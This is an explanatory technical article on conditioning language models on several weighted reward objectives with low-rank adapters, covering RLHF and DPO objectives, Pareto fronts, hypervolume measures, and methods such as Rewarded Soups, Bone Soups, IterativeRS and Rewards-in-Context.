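# Conditioning language models on multiple reward objectives through parameter-efficient fine-tuning

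## One model, several rewards, and a small trainable part

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on less data so that it gives useful answers. Fine-tuning usually optimizes a single quality score, but people want several qualities from an assistant, and some of these conflict. The standard example is helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks for the different ways to steal a car, the helpful response is a full answer and the harmless one is a refusal. A developer who fine-tunes toward a single score makes the same trade-off for every user.

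To condition a model on multiple rewards, the developer trains it on all the qualities together, along with a list of weights for how much each quality counts. Whoever runs the model sets those weights afterwards. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of children, who need an extremely safe assistant, and chemists, who already know the hazards and mostly want help. Many of the methods leave the original model (the base model) unchanged and train only a small add-on, called an adapter, with well under one per cent as many parameters.

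### Rewards and how a model learns from them

Each quality that the training aims to improve is an objective, and each objective has a reward R_i(x, y), a function that scores a response y to a prompt x, with higher scores for better responses. Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers train a second neural network, a reward model, on human judgements of responses and use its output as the score. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, scored harmlessness and helpfulness with two such networks, both built on the small language model GPT-2 large. Other rewards are computed by ordinary code. Zhong and colleagues rewarded conciseness by giving full marks up to a set length and deducting marks linearly beyond it. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*,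 checked whether the final number in a maths answer was right.

An objective therefore means whatever its reward measures, which may be less than its name suggests. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, "humour" is the output of a classifier for humorous text, which scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations.

The usual way to train on a reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model with parameters θ assigns a probability π_θ(y | x) to each response, and in this setting it goes by the name of a policy. The policy writes responses to a batch of training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts θ so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Without any restraint the policy tends to drift toward odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference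 policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood when this stage began:

$$J_i(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_i(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) define the penalty for each response as β times the logarithm of π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). If training makes a response ten times as probable, its reward falls by 2.3β, or 0.46 at β = 0.2. Setting β to zero removes the penalty, while the policy hardly changes if β is very large.

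Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same goal without a separate reward model. Its data are pairs of responses to one prompt, a preferred y_w and a rejected y_l, and for objective i it maximises

$$J_{\mathrm{DPO},i}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

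where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each β log term plays the part of a reward, and training widens the gap between the preferred response and the rejected one. Standard DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, whereas RLHF scores what the policy writes at that moment. The difference matters more than usual when the policy's behaviour depends on a setting, because only fresh responses show what the policy does under each setting.

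### Weights, trade-offs and the Pareto front

With m objectives, a preference vector λ = (λ_1, …, λ_m) lists how much each one counts. Its entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The simplest way to use it is linear scalarisation, which turns the m rewards into one by the weighted sum

$$\lambda_1R_1 + \lambda_2R_2 + \dots + \lambda_mR_m$$

Suppose model A has mean scores of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and model B has 0.5 and 0.6. With λ = (0.8, 0.2), A has the higher weighted sum, 0.68 to 0.52. With λ = (0.5, 0.5), B has the higher sum, 0.55 to 0.50. The ranking switches at a helpfulness weight of about 0.57.

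The effect of a weight depends on the units of the two rewards. If helpfulness scores ran over a range ten times as wide as the other reward's, equal weights would in effect favor helpfulness. A weight of 0.5 gives each reward equal influence only when their scores have comparable spreads, so developers often rescale the rewards first.

Ordinary training on a single score already contains a λ that nobody chose. People who label one response as better than another weigh its qualities differently. Zhong and colleagues show that if each labeller's judgement is a weighted sum of the same underlying rewards, training on the pooled labels optimises the average of their weightings. If half of the labellers give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, training optimises for a weight of 0.5, which none of them used.

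Some results can be compared without weighting the objectives. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, scores of (0.5, 0.6) dominate (0.4, 0.5), but neither (0.8, 0.2) nor (0.5, 0.6) dominates the other. A policy is Pareto optimal if no achievable policy dominates it, which means that improving its score on one objective would lower its score on another. The Pareto front is the set of score combinations that Pareto optimal policies reach.

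A model below the Pareto front can still improve on every reward at once. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes conflict between rewards as occurring mostly near the front, so two objectives that improve together early in training may still conflict later. Similarly, a method that beats another on both helpfulness and harmlessness has not removed the trade-off between them, because the weaker method was short of the front.

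Under linear scalarisation, a policy that maximises a weighted sum with every weight above zero is Pareto optimal, since any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. But some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximise any weighted sum. If a third model with scores (0.6, 0.35) were added to the two above, neither of them would dominate it, but no λ would give it the highest weighted sum, because its scores lie below the straight line between theirs. Other ways of combining rewards, such as the weighted Tchebycheff rule that Zhong and colleagues also tried, can select such policies.

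### Three ways to serve many weightings

Suppose a developer wants to offer eleven settings, with helpfulness weighted at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The direct approach is to train a separate model, called a specialist, for each setting by running RLHF on the weighted sum for that λ. Lee and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, an open model of about 7 billion parameters, on a helpfulness and harmlessness task. The eleven runs took 101.94 GPU hours, a little over nine each. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of objectives. Zhong and colleagues tested weights in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 vectors for three objectives, 56 for four and 126 for five. For ten objectives, they widened the steps to 0.25 and still had 715 vectors. A user who wants a weighting between the grid points has to use the nearest one or wait for another run.

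A cheaper approach trains one specialist per objective and combines them afterwards. The most common way of combining them is parameter averaging, which mixes the specialists' weights in the proportions λ. Ghari and colleagues set the two recipes next to each other, and the difference is one of order. In the direct approach the rewards go into the sum first and training follows:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i J_i(\pi_\theta)$$

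With averaging, training comes first and the sum comes last:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = \arg\max_\theta J_i(\pi_\theta)$$

Two objectives require two training runs (18.53 GPU hours in the comparison by Lee and colleagues), and every weighting is then available immediately. But the second recipe never trains the mixture, so whether a half-and-half average of two networks behaves like a network trained on a half-and-half reward has to be tested. Ghari and colleagues warn that the merged model can do badly on all objectives if the specialists' weights have moved far apart.

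The third approach trains a single conditioned policy π_θ(y | x, λ), which takes λ as an input alongside the prompt. At each training step the developer draws a λ at random from some distribution p over all possible weightings and feeds it to the policy. The policy writes its responses under that setting, every reward scores them, and the update uses the weighted sum with the same λ. Over many steps this maximises

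$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,\lambda)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_iR_i(x,y)\right]$$

less the KL penalty, as before. The target for each single λ has a known form. The ideal response probabilities are proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_iR_i(x,y)\right)$$

so the job of the conditioned policy is to stand in for this whole family of distributions with one set of parameters. If the network were flexible enough, maximising the average over λ would come to the same thing as maximising at every λ separately, and the one model would match every specialist. Real networks have to share their capacity between weightings, and p then matters: a λ that rarely comes up in training contributes little to the average, and the policy can afford to be poor there.

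The conditioned policy of Lee and colleagues took 8.95 GPU hours to train, about the same as one specialist and the least of any method in their comparison. Their version of Panacea, which also trains a single conditioned model, took 20.37 GPU hours, so training one conditioned model can take more compute than training one specialist.

A developer can supply λ to the network as text in the prompt or let λ alter the parameters directly. The second option is difficult for a model with billions of parameters, but adapters make it manageable.

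### Low-rank adapters and the singular value form

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large weight matrices, each of which multiplies a vector of numbers passing through the network. In a model of about 7 billion parameters a typical matrix W_0 has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze W_0 and learn only a correction to it, under the constraint that the correction is the product of two thin matrices:

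$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here B has 4096 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 4096 columns, r is the rank of the adapter, and α is a fixed scaling constant. At r = 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, or 65,536 in total, which is one trainable number for every 256 in the original matrix. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and training begins exactly from the base model.

The constraint is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning for a particular purpose needs changes in only a few directions. The 2021 experiments supported this fairly well. On the GLUE benchmark of language understanding, RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, averaged 87.2 with a 0.3-million-parameter adapter and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. In preliminary experiments with a 7-billion-parameter chat model in 2024, Zhong and colleagues found that a rank of only 4 gave results comparable to full fine-tuning.

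The savings are most obvious in storage. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues estimated that one hundred separately fine-tuned copies would take up about 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with a hundred adapters would take up about 354 gigabytes. Once training ends, a developer can also add BA into W_0 and run the result at the same speed as the original. But the merged matrix serves only one purpose, so a server cannot easily process requests for different purposes in the same batch. An adapter whose values depend on λ has the same problem when users ask for different weightings at the same time, unless the server keeps the adapter separate and does some extra computation.

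Even an adapter is a lot to control with two or three numbers. Zhong and colleagues count nearly 20 million parameters in a rank-8 adapter for a whole 7-billion-parameter model, and they rejected the idea of generating a fresh adapter for every λ as too hard to train. They turned to a different way of writing the correction, which comes from the singular value decomposition. Any matrix M can take the form

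$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_j \sigma_j u_j v_j^{\top}$$

where the columns u_j of U are perpendicular to one another and of length 1, the columns v_j of V likewise, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers σ_j, the singular values. Each term in the sum does a simple job. It measures how much of the input points along v_j, multiplies that amount by σ_j, and sends the result out along u_j. The singular values are volume controls for the separate channels.

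An adapter in this form, SVD-LoRA, is

$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

with U and V thin and all three parts trainable. A penalty during training pushes the columns of U and V toward being perpendicular, so the match with a true singular value decomposition is approximate. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, the parameter count goes up from 65,536 to 65,544. The eight extra numbers are the diagonal of Σ, and they give a short λ a natural place to act on the whole correction.

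### Measuring a steerable model

To test a conditioned policy, researchers run the same prompts through it under a range of weightings and average each reward over the prompts. With two objectives, they commonly use eleven weightings from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Each weighting λ gives one point in score space. Four measures summarise these points, and a method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

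Hypervolume is the area (the volume, with three or more objectives) of the region that the points dominate, bounded by a fixed reference point at the bad end of the scales. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) describes it as one of the most widely used measures for such sets. With the reference at (0, 0), the point (0.8, 0.2) dominates a rectangle of area 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and (0.5, 0.6) dominates one of area 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The rectangles overlap in an area of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which should count only once, so the hypervolume is 0.16 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.36. Adding a point at (0.4, 0.5) would not change this, since (0.5, 0.6) dominates it. If every point in set B is matched or beaten by some point in set A, but not the reverse, A always has the larger hypervolume.

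Hypervolume does not measure whether changing the weights λ changes the model's scores. A model that scores (0.6, 0.6) for every λ also has a hypervolume of 0.36. Span does measure this. It is the difference between an objective's highest and lowest mean score as λ varies, so it is zero for that model. However, a method can increase its span just by scoring badly at one end of the range of λ.

A reversal is a drop in an objective's mean score when its weight rises by one step. If mean helpfulness scores are 4.1, 4.4, 4.3 and 4.9 as the weight on helpfulness rises, there is one reversal, and a user who moved from the second setting to the third got slightly less helpful responses. Karouzos and Aletras count any drop larger than a millionth. On their 300-problem maths test, one more wrong answer is enough to produce a reversal, so one or two reversals are weak evidence of a fault.

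The last measure, the inner product, measures whether the model's behaviour matches the setting. It is the weighted sum of the scores obtained under λ, using that same λ as the weights, averaged over all the weightings in the test. For example, if the setting (1, 0) produces scores of (0.8, 0.2) and the setting (0, 1) produces (0.5, 0.6), the weighted sums are 0.8 and 0.6, and the inner product is 0.7. If each setting produced the other's scores instead, the inner product would drop to 0.35, but hypervolume and span would not change.

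Hypervolumes from different papers do not compare, even when the task has the same name. The number carries the units of the rewards. Zhong and colleagues multiplied the outputs of their own reward models by 5 to match the scale of a published pair, and with two objectives a step like that multiplies every area by 25. Values in a single table of theirs run from 0.01 to 17,097, because the rows differ in the kind of score and in the number of objectives. Rescaling alone is harmless within one comparison, since, as Guerreiro and colleagues note, it leaves the ranking of the sets unchanged. Moving the reference point can change the ranking as well, as the two small examples above show:

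| Reference point | Points (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6) | Single point (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 2.76 | 2.56 |
| (0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.12 | 0.16 |

A distant reference point favours sets with good extremes. A close one can exclude those extremes. In the last row, the point (0.8, 0.2) contributes nothing because its harmlessness is no better than the reference point's. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) gives a common rule, which sets the reference point slightly below the worst value among the non-dominated points on each objective.

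Papers on language models choose the reference point for hypervolume in different ways. Karouzos and Aletras rescale each helpfulness and harmlessness score s to (s + 9)/18 and use (0, 0) as the reference point, which corresponds to a raw score of −9 on both axes. An area of 0.50 on their scale would be 162 in raw units. Lee and colleagues take the worst score on each objective among all the methods they compare, then subtract a tenth of the range. Adding one very poor baseline therefore moves the reference point and raises the hypervolume of every other method, even though their scores have not changed.

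## Averaging separately trained adapters: Rewarded Soups and its successors

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work on averaging builds on. The method is named after "model soups", an earlier technique that averages several copies of a network trained for the same goal with different settings. A rewarded soup instead averages copies trained for different goals.

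The recipe is the parameter averaging introduced in the previous section. All the specialists start from one model that already follows instructions, each trains by reinforcement learning on its own reward R_i with no contact between the runs, and their average in the proportions λ costs no more to run than a single model. If the specialists are adapters on a shared base model, only the adapters differ, and the mixture in each layer is

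$$W(\lambda) = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i B_iA_i$$

A developer can set the mixing proportions equal to the user's weights, or try several mixtures on held-out prompts and keep the one that scores best for that user. Trying mixtures requires generating and scoring responses, but no training.

### Linear mode connectivity

It isn't obvious that averaging adapters should work, because a language model is a highly non-linear function of its weights. If two networks start from different random weights, their average usually performs badly. The two may even compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, in which case averaging combines unrelated neurons.

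Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model behave differently. Along the straight line between their weights, performance tends not to collapse, and researchers call this property linear mode connectivity. Earlier work defined it for a single measure such as accuracy. Rame and colleagues extended it to several rewards by requiring, for every reward R_k and every λ,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

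where R_k(θ) is the mean reward of the model with weights θ. If one specialist scores 0.8 on helpfulness and the other 0.4, the half-and-half mixture has to score at least 0.6.

According to Rewarded Soups, averaging works because the specialists' weights stay close together. When two networks have nearly equal weights, averaging the weights gives almost the same output as averaging the networks' predictions, with an error that grows as the square of the distance between the weights. Pre-training keeps this distance small.

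The condition is fairly weak, though, because it guarantees only that a mixture is no worse than a blend of the specialists' scores. The mixture could still fall far short of a model trained for that λ. Rame and colleagues state the stronger claim, that the mixtures trace out the Pareto front, as a separate working hypothesis.

### The 2023 experiments

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, with low-rank adapters trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. For summaries of Reuters news and Reddit posts, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored faithfulness to the source. Given a news story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the adapter trained for completeness produced a summary that covered the killing of suspected vampires and the response of the UN and the US embassy. The adapter trained for faithfulness produced only "Malawi vigilante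 violence has caused widespread panic and death." Summaries from the averaged adapters mostly became less detailed as the weight on the faithfulness adapter increased.

In the two-reward language tasks, the mixtures scored above the straight line between the two specialists, so the connectivity condition held. It still held when training on the Reuters news task ran twice as long. To test the stronger hypothesis, Rame and colleagues trained separate models on weighted sums of the two summary rewards and compared the fronts. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better, unlike with ordinary hypervolume. On Reuters news, the separately trained models did better, with 0.340 to the soup's 0.367. On Reddit, the soup was slightly ahead, with 1.176 to 1.186.

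These are good results for two training runs, but the tests were easy. Responses were at most 32 tokens long. For the chat assistant, the technical questions and the film reviews, the reward models all measured roughly the same thing, whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in their architecture and training. Averaging did worse when the rewards conflicted more. In an image generation experiment with two aesthetic rewards and a third for avoiding unsafe images, a model trained on the combined reward beat the soup. The third reward conflicted with the other two because low-quality images triggered the safety detector less often. Rame and colleagues acknowledged that soups would probably do less well with fully antagonistic rewards, since the specialists would end up further apart.

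Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the same idea to directly conflicting style preferences, such as answers for a schoolchild versus answers for a PhD student. They trained six specialists, two for each of three dimensions, and averaged three at a time, one from each dimension, to serve eight combinations. With ten dimensions, twenty specialists would cover 1,024 combinations. Their method had the best average win rate of six methods with GPT-4 as judge, at 55.2%. With human judges it came second, at 55.3% against 58.7% for a single model trained on all eight combinations with the preferences stated in its prompt. The test had only 50 prompts, so neither ranking is very reliable.

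### Averaging products and averaging factors

The formula for W(λ) averages the products B_iA_i. Averaging the B matrices and the A matrices separately gives a different model, although the result fits into one adapter of the original size.

In the smallest case, each matrix is a single number. If B_1 = A_1 = 1 and B_2 = A_2 = −1, both products are 1, so the two adapters make the same change to the base model, and the mean of their products is also 1. But the averaged factors are both 0, so their product is 0 and the merged adapter leaves the base model unchanged.

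Multiplying out the averaged factors shows where the error comes from:

$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac14\big(B_1A_1+B_2A_2\big)+\tfrac14\big(B_1A_2+B_2A_1\big)$$

The last bracket pairs one specialist's B with the other's A, which were never trained together. The same problem occurs in federated learning, where many devices train adapters on private data and a server averages them. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these cross terms "chimeric" because they correspond to no adaptation that any device could have learned. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) reports that merging the factors separately typically lowered average performance by more than 10% compared with merging the products.

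Averaging the products has a drawback too, because the sum of two rank-8 products can have rank 16. The higher rank is awkward if training has to continue, so *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the factors instead and adds the resulting error to the frozen weight matrix. A soup needs no further training, so the developer can add the sum directly to W_0, or place the scaled B matrices side by side and stack the A matrices to make one rank-16 adapter that equals the sum exactly.

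### Why the middle of the range can be poor

Even a correct average has a weakness at intermediate weightings because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a combination rule produces these trade-offs at inference and training never optimises them. How much this hurts performance depends on the shapes of the rewards.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example in which the model has just two parameters, x and y:

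$$R_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad R_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The specialist for R_1 is at (1, 1) and the one for R_2 is at (3, −1). With λ = (0.5, 0.5), averaging gives (2, 0), where the weighted reward is −3.5. The optimum is (2, −0.6), where it is −2.6. An error in y lowers R_2 four times as much as it lowers R_1, so the optimum is closer to the value of y that maximizes R_2, but averaging cannot take this into account.

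The best mixture on the line between the specialists puts about 71% of the weight on the R_2 specialist and scores −2.86. This recovers most of the loss but not all of it, because the optimum isn't on the line.

Rame and colleagues had already derived a bound on this loss for quadratic rewards like these. The bound depends on how much the curvatures of the two rewards differ in any one direction. Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's. The half-and-half soup then scores 0.75. If the curvatures differ by at most a factor of 2, no model can score above 0.78, so the soup is close to optimal. If they differ by up to a factor of 10, the limit rises to 0.92. Real rewards are not quadratic in a language model's weights, so the bound is only a rough guide to when averaging should work. The Conditional Language Policy paper, covered in a later section, includes a proof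 that averaging can fail.

### Bone Soups: specialists trained on mixtures

One fix is to train some models on more balanced mixtures of the rewards. Rame and colleagues tried this in image captioning, where adding a model trained on an equal mix of the two rewards improved the soup's Pareto front. Bone Soups, by Xie and colleagues, still trains only one model per objective, but it trains each on a skewed mixture of all the rewards, with weight β on the model's main objective and the remainder split equally among the others.

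For two objectives and β = 0.7, one specialist trains on 0.7R_1 + 0.3R_2 and the other on 0.3R_1 + 0.7R_2. Using λ directly as the mixing proportions would now be wrong, since λ = (0.7, 0.3) should return the R_1-leaning specialist unmixed. The merging coefficients c have to satisfy

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}c_1\\c_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_1\\\lambda_2\end{pmatrix}
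\quad\Rightarrow\quad
c_1 = 1.75\lambda_1-0.75\lambda_2,\quad c_2 = 1.75\lambda_2-0.75\lambda_1$$

For λ = (0.6, 0.4) this gives c = (0.75, 0.25), and for λ = (0.9, 0.1) it gives c = (1.5, −0.5). The negative coefficient means the merged model lies beyond the first specialist, on the side away from the second. Any weight above 0.7 or below 0.3 requires this kind of extrapolation.

Applying β = 0.7 to the two-parameter example shows what the method gains and what it gives up. The last two columns give the shortfall from the best possible weighted reward:

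| λ | Bone Soups coefficients | Shortfall, Rewarded Soups | Shortfall, Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.75, −0.75) | 0 | 0.73 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (1, 0) | 0.84 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (0, 1) | 0.51 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (−0.75, 1.75) | 0 | 0.18 |

Bone Soups almost eliminates the error in the middle but introduces one at the ends, where Rewarded Soups is exact by construction.

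With real models, the ends came out better than this example suggests. In question answering, Xie and colleagues found that extrapolated models beat the single-reward specialists on the specialists' own rewards. They attribute this to steadier training. A single reward model sometimes gives misleading signals, and in their runs the single-reward policy drifted from its starting point faster and reached the early-stopping threshold sooner. If they are right, the advantage at the ends should shrink as reward models become more reliable.

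To choose β, they trained specialists at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the usual steps and kept the value with the largest hypervolume. They also added a last step that pushes the merged model 10 to 50% further away from the starting model, with the amount chosen on validation data. The hypervolumes were:

| Base model and task | Trade-off | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, long answers | factuality, relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
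| T5-large, long answers | completeness, relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| T5-large, long answers | factuality, completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Llama 2 7B, assistant | helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Llama 2 7B, assistant | helpfulness, humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Llama 2 7B, Reddit summaries | faithfulness, general preference | 0.61 | 1.12 |

Solving for the coefficients was necessary. When Xie and colleagues merged the same specialists but used λ directly as the coefficients, the result was worse than Rewarded Soups on factuality and completeness and only slightly better on the other two question-answering trade-offs. The exact training mixture seems to matter less. In a comparison of twelve variants, Rewarded Soups ranked last on all three trade-offs, behind eight arbitrarily chosen mixtures, one of which tied for second place overall. Some of the gain on helpfulness and harmlessness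 may come from the final step away from the starting model, which improved the front by itself. All scores came from reward models and GPT-4 rather than human judges.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also use negative coefficients in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. For each objective, they train one model with DPO on the usual response pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that it learns, for example, to be unhelpful. They subtract the second model's weights from the first's to get a "preference vector" (unrelated to λ), which they add to the base model with an adjustable strength. The strengths needn't sum to 1, so a user can turn up both objectives at once. On Llama 3.1 8B, with both strengths at 1, this method scored higher than a rewarded soup on helpfulness (2.00 to 1.81) but lower on harmlessness (3.25 to 5.57). The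 same pattern held on two other models. The soup's specialists were trained with PPO rather than DPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

All these methods merge by a fixed formula. Pareto Merging, which a later section covers, learns how the merged model should depend on λ.

### Merging during training

IterativeRS, a method from Ghari and colleagues, directly limits how far the specialists drift apart. The specialists train separately for k steps, the developer merges them, and every specialist restarts from the merged model for the next k steps.

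The interval k connects the two older recipes. If k equals the whole length of training, there is a single merge at the end, which is Rewarded Soups. If k = 1, every specialist takes one step from the same shared weights ρ before the merge. With plain gradient steps of size η and merging weights λ,

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\big(\rho+\eta\nabla J_i(\rho)\big) = \rho+\eta\nabla\sum_i\lambda_iJ_i(\rho)$$

which is one step of ordinary training on the weighted sum. Values in between let each specialist learn something particular to its reward while limiting how far the group spreads. Ghari and colleagues also prove a convergence bound, but it assumes convex losses, which language models don't have, and it doesn't single out a best k. They recommend monitoring performance on validation data.

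They tested IterativeRS on summarizing Reddit posts with Llama 3.2 3B, merging every 40 steps over 160 steps of training. At each merge they tried seven sets of merging weights and kept the best. For Rewarded Soups, they chose from the same seven sets at the end of training. IterativeRS averaged 0.485 over three reward models and a standard measure of word overlap, compared with 0.473 for Rewarded Soups and 0.453 for training on the combined reward. It also scored highest on each of the three reward models.

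The method also achieved a higher average reward than Rewarded Soups on two scientific tasks. For small molecules it averaged 1.40 against 1.31, but its scores were less evenly balanced across the three objectives. For DNA sequences it averaged 0.593 against 0.567 when trained with PPO, but only 0.583 against 0.581 with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, a difference that could easily be noise between training runs.

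IterativeRS also loses the main advantage of a soup, which is that the developer can choose the weights after training. It uses the weights λ at every merge, so the developer has to fix them before training starts, and each run yields one model for one weighting. Ghari and colleagues gave all three objectives equal weight in every task. A service that offers eleven settings would need eleven runs, the same number as training a specialist for each setting.

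## Writing the weights into the prompt: from Rewards-in-Context to MAESTRO

Parameter averaging builds a different set of weights for every λ, whereas a prompt-conditioned policy uses one set for all users and receives λ as text alongside the user's request. This requires no change to the network, since a language model already follows written instructions. A server can also handle different values of λ in one batch, because only the text differs.

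Developers can still train such a policy through an adapter. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on Llama 2 7B, and two later methods, MOC and MAESTRO, use the same rank. Because these methods put λ in the prompt, the adapter BA is the same for every λ, whereas averaging and the methods of later sections change the adapter with λ.

The text can give either target scores, such as a helpfulness of 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, or relative weights, such as 80% for harmlessness and 20% for helpfulness. Any stored response can be used to train on target scores, because a reward model can score it and the developer can write that score into the prompt. But a stored response doesn't come with a weighting, so the methods that use relative weights have the policy generate new responses during training and favour the ones that do well under the stated weights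 λ.

### Target scores: SteerLM and Controllable Preference Optimization

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from human ratings of responses on attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness. An attribute prediction model learns to predict these ratings and then labels large existing datasets. The developer then fine-tunes the language model to produce each response from its prompt and attribute values. In the version that *HelpSteer* (2023) describes, the prediction model scores nine attributes from 0 to 4. According to *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), the original method relies on one large fine-tuning run over existing responses, optionally followed by a final stage that samples new responses from the model.

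Nothing in the main run checks whether the model's own responses match the values in the prompt. *HelpSteer2* (2024) addresses this with SteerLM 2.0. By Bayes' rule, the ideal probability of a response y, given attributes a, is proportional to

$$P(a\,|\,x,y)\,P(y\,|\,x)$$

The first factor is the probability that the response has those attributes, and the second is how likely the response was to begin with. The original SteerLM model generates several responses to each prompt, and a KL divergence loss pulls the new model toward this ideal distribution. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the older format as a baseline, fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with a list of attributes and levels at the front of each prompt.

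*Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a second stage after supervised fine-tuning. The first stage puts a desired level for each objective in the prompt, and the second trains the model with a version of DPO that uses the same levels. The reasoning is that ordinary fine-tuning data mixes responses with different priorities, so a model trained without those priorities in the prompt has to fit conflicting examples. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, object that the method needs a score on every objective for every response, while most preference datasets cover a single objective.

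### Rewards-in-Context

Rewards-in-Context (RiC) uses reward models to supply the missing scores. Yang and colleagues scored every response in their dataset on every objective, rescaled each reward to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and rounded to one decimal place. They then added the scores to the end of the prompt, each after a marker for its reward. If a response is 1.2 standard deviations above average on helpfulness and 0.4 below average on harmlessness, the model learns to produce it from the user's question followed by 1.2 and −0.4. The loss is that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning:

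$$-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t\,|\,x,R_1(x,y),\dots,R_m(x,y),y_{<t}\big)$$

where y_t is the t-th token of the response. Poor responses are useful here too, since their low scores teach the model what low scores mean.

The user supplies λ, however, and the model expects scores. Yang and colleagues convert each weight into a target T_i:

$$T_i=\begin{cases}R_i^{\max} & \text{if }\lambda_i\ge 1/m\\[2pt] R_i^{\min}+m\lambda_i\,(R_i^{\max}-R_i^{\min}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

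This is why RiC needs each reward's range. Suppose both rewards run from −4 to 4. Then λ = (0.8, 0.2) gives targets of 4 and −0.8, and λ = (0.5, 0.5) gives 4 and 4. A simpler rule places each target a fraction λ_i of the way from the minimum to the maximum. At (0.5, 0.5) it gives 0 and 0, which corresponds to an average response on both objectives. This rule performed worse in the RiC paper's tests.

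The highest and lowest scores in a dataset can be outliers, so Yang and colleagues replaced them with the extremes of 50,000 random draws from a normal distribution, usually around ±4. These targets lie at the edge of the data. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one response in 30,000 would reach 4 on a given reward, and hardly any would reach 4 on two conflicting rewards.

An online stage fills in some of this region. Yang and colleagues had the model answer 20,000 prompts with one reward target drawn at random and the others set to their maximums. They discarded any response that fell below the 70th percentile on all the rewards and fine-tuned on the rest, together with original data that passed the same filter. Training without this stage gave a reasonable front, and adding it moved the front outward.

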